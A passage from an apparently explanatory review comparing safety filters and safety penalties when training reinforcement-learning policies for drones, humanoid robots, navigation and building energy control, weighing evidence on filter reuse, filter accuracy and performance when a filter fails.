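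Oh and colleagues note that a separate filter can also be reused for any number of tasks, as long as the system and its failure states stay the same. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a safety policy alongside the task policy but keep the two separate, so the filter also works with other task policies. A policy that has not trained with the filter can still chatter or get lower return when the filter is applied, as happened on the drone, so reuse works best if each new policy trains with the filter first.

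The safety guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. Sue and colleagues state that their filter loses its guarantee when the learned values are imperfect, and they compensate by raising the threshold at which it intervenes. This makes the filter safer but less permissive, so it can reduce return. FAITH has no formal guarantee either. When a filter can be wrong, it helps if the policy seldom outputs dangerous actions.

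The strongest reason for a policy to learn the constraint as well is that the filter may fail. In the navigation test, adding the safety reward did not measurably reduce performance with the filter on. If the filter had failed, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward would still have reached its goal in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with 38.7 per cent for the policy trained with the filter alone. On the simulated drone, a correction weight of 10 reduced the return by less than 2 per cent and made the flight smoother. In the building-energy task of Markgraf and colleagues, however, the penalty that eliminated interventions also lowered the return considerably.

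The available evidence favours training with both a filter and a penalty and then keeping the filter. The argument that a humanoid cannot run a filter is weaker now that FAITH's filter, a small network, runs 50 times a second on the same type of robot that climbed the stairs without one. Noisy perception remains a problem, but it also affects a policy that has learned the constraint, which still needs obstacle positions.

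If a policy trains only in simulation and must later run without a filter, training with one may add little. Across the experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, training with a penalty for violations and no filter most consistently produced the policies that did best without a filter. Similarly, in the navigation results, the safety reward alone did almost as well as the full method. So a filter is most useful during training when the policy learns on real hardware and must avoid the collisions that an unprotected policy learns from.
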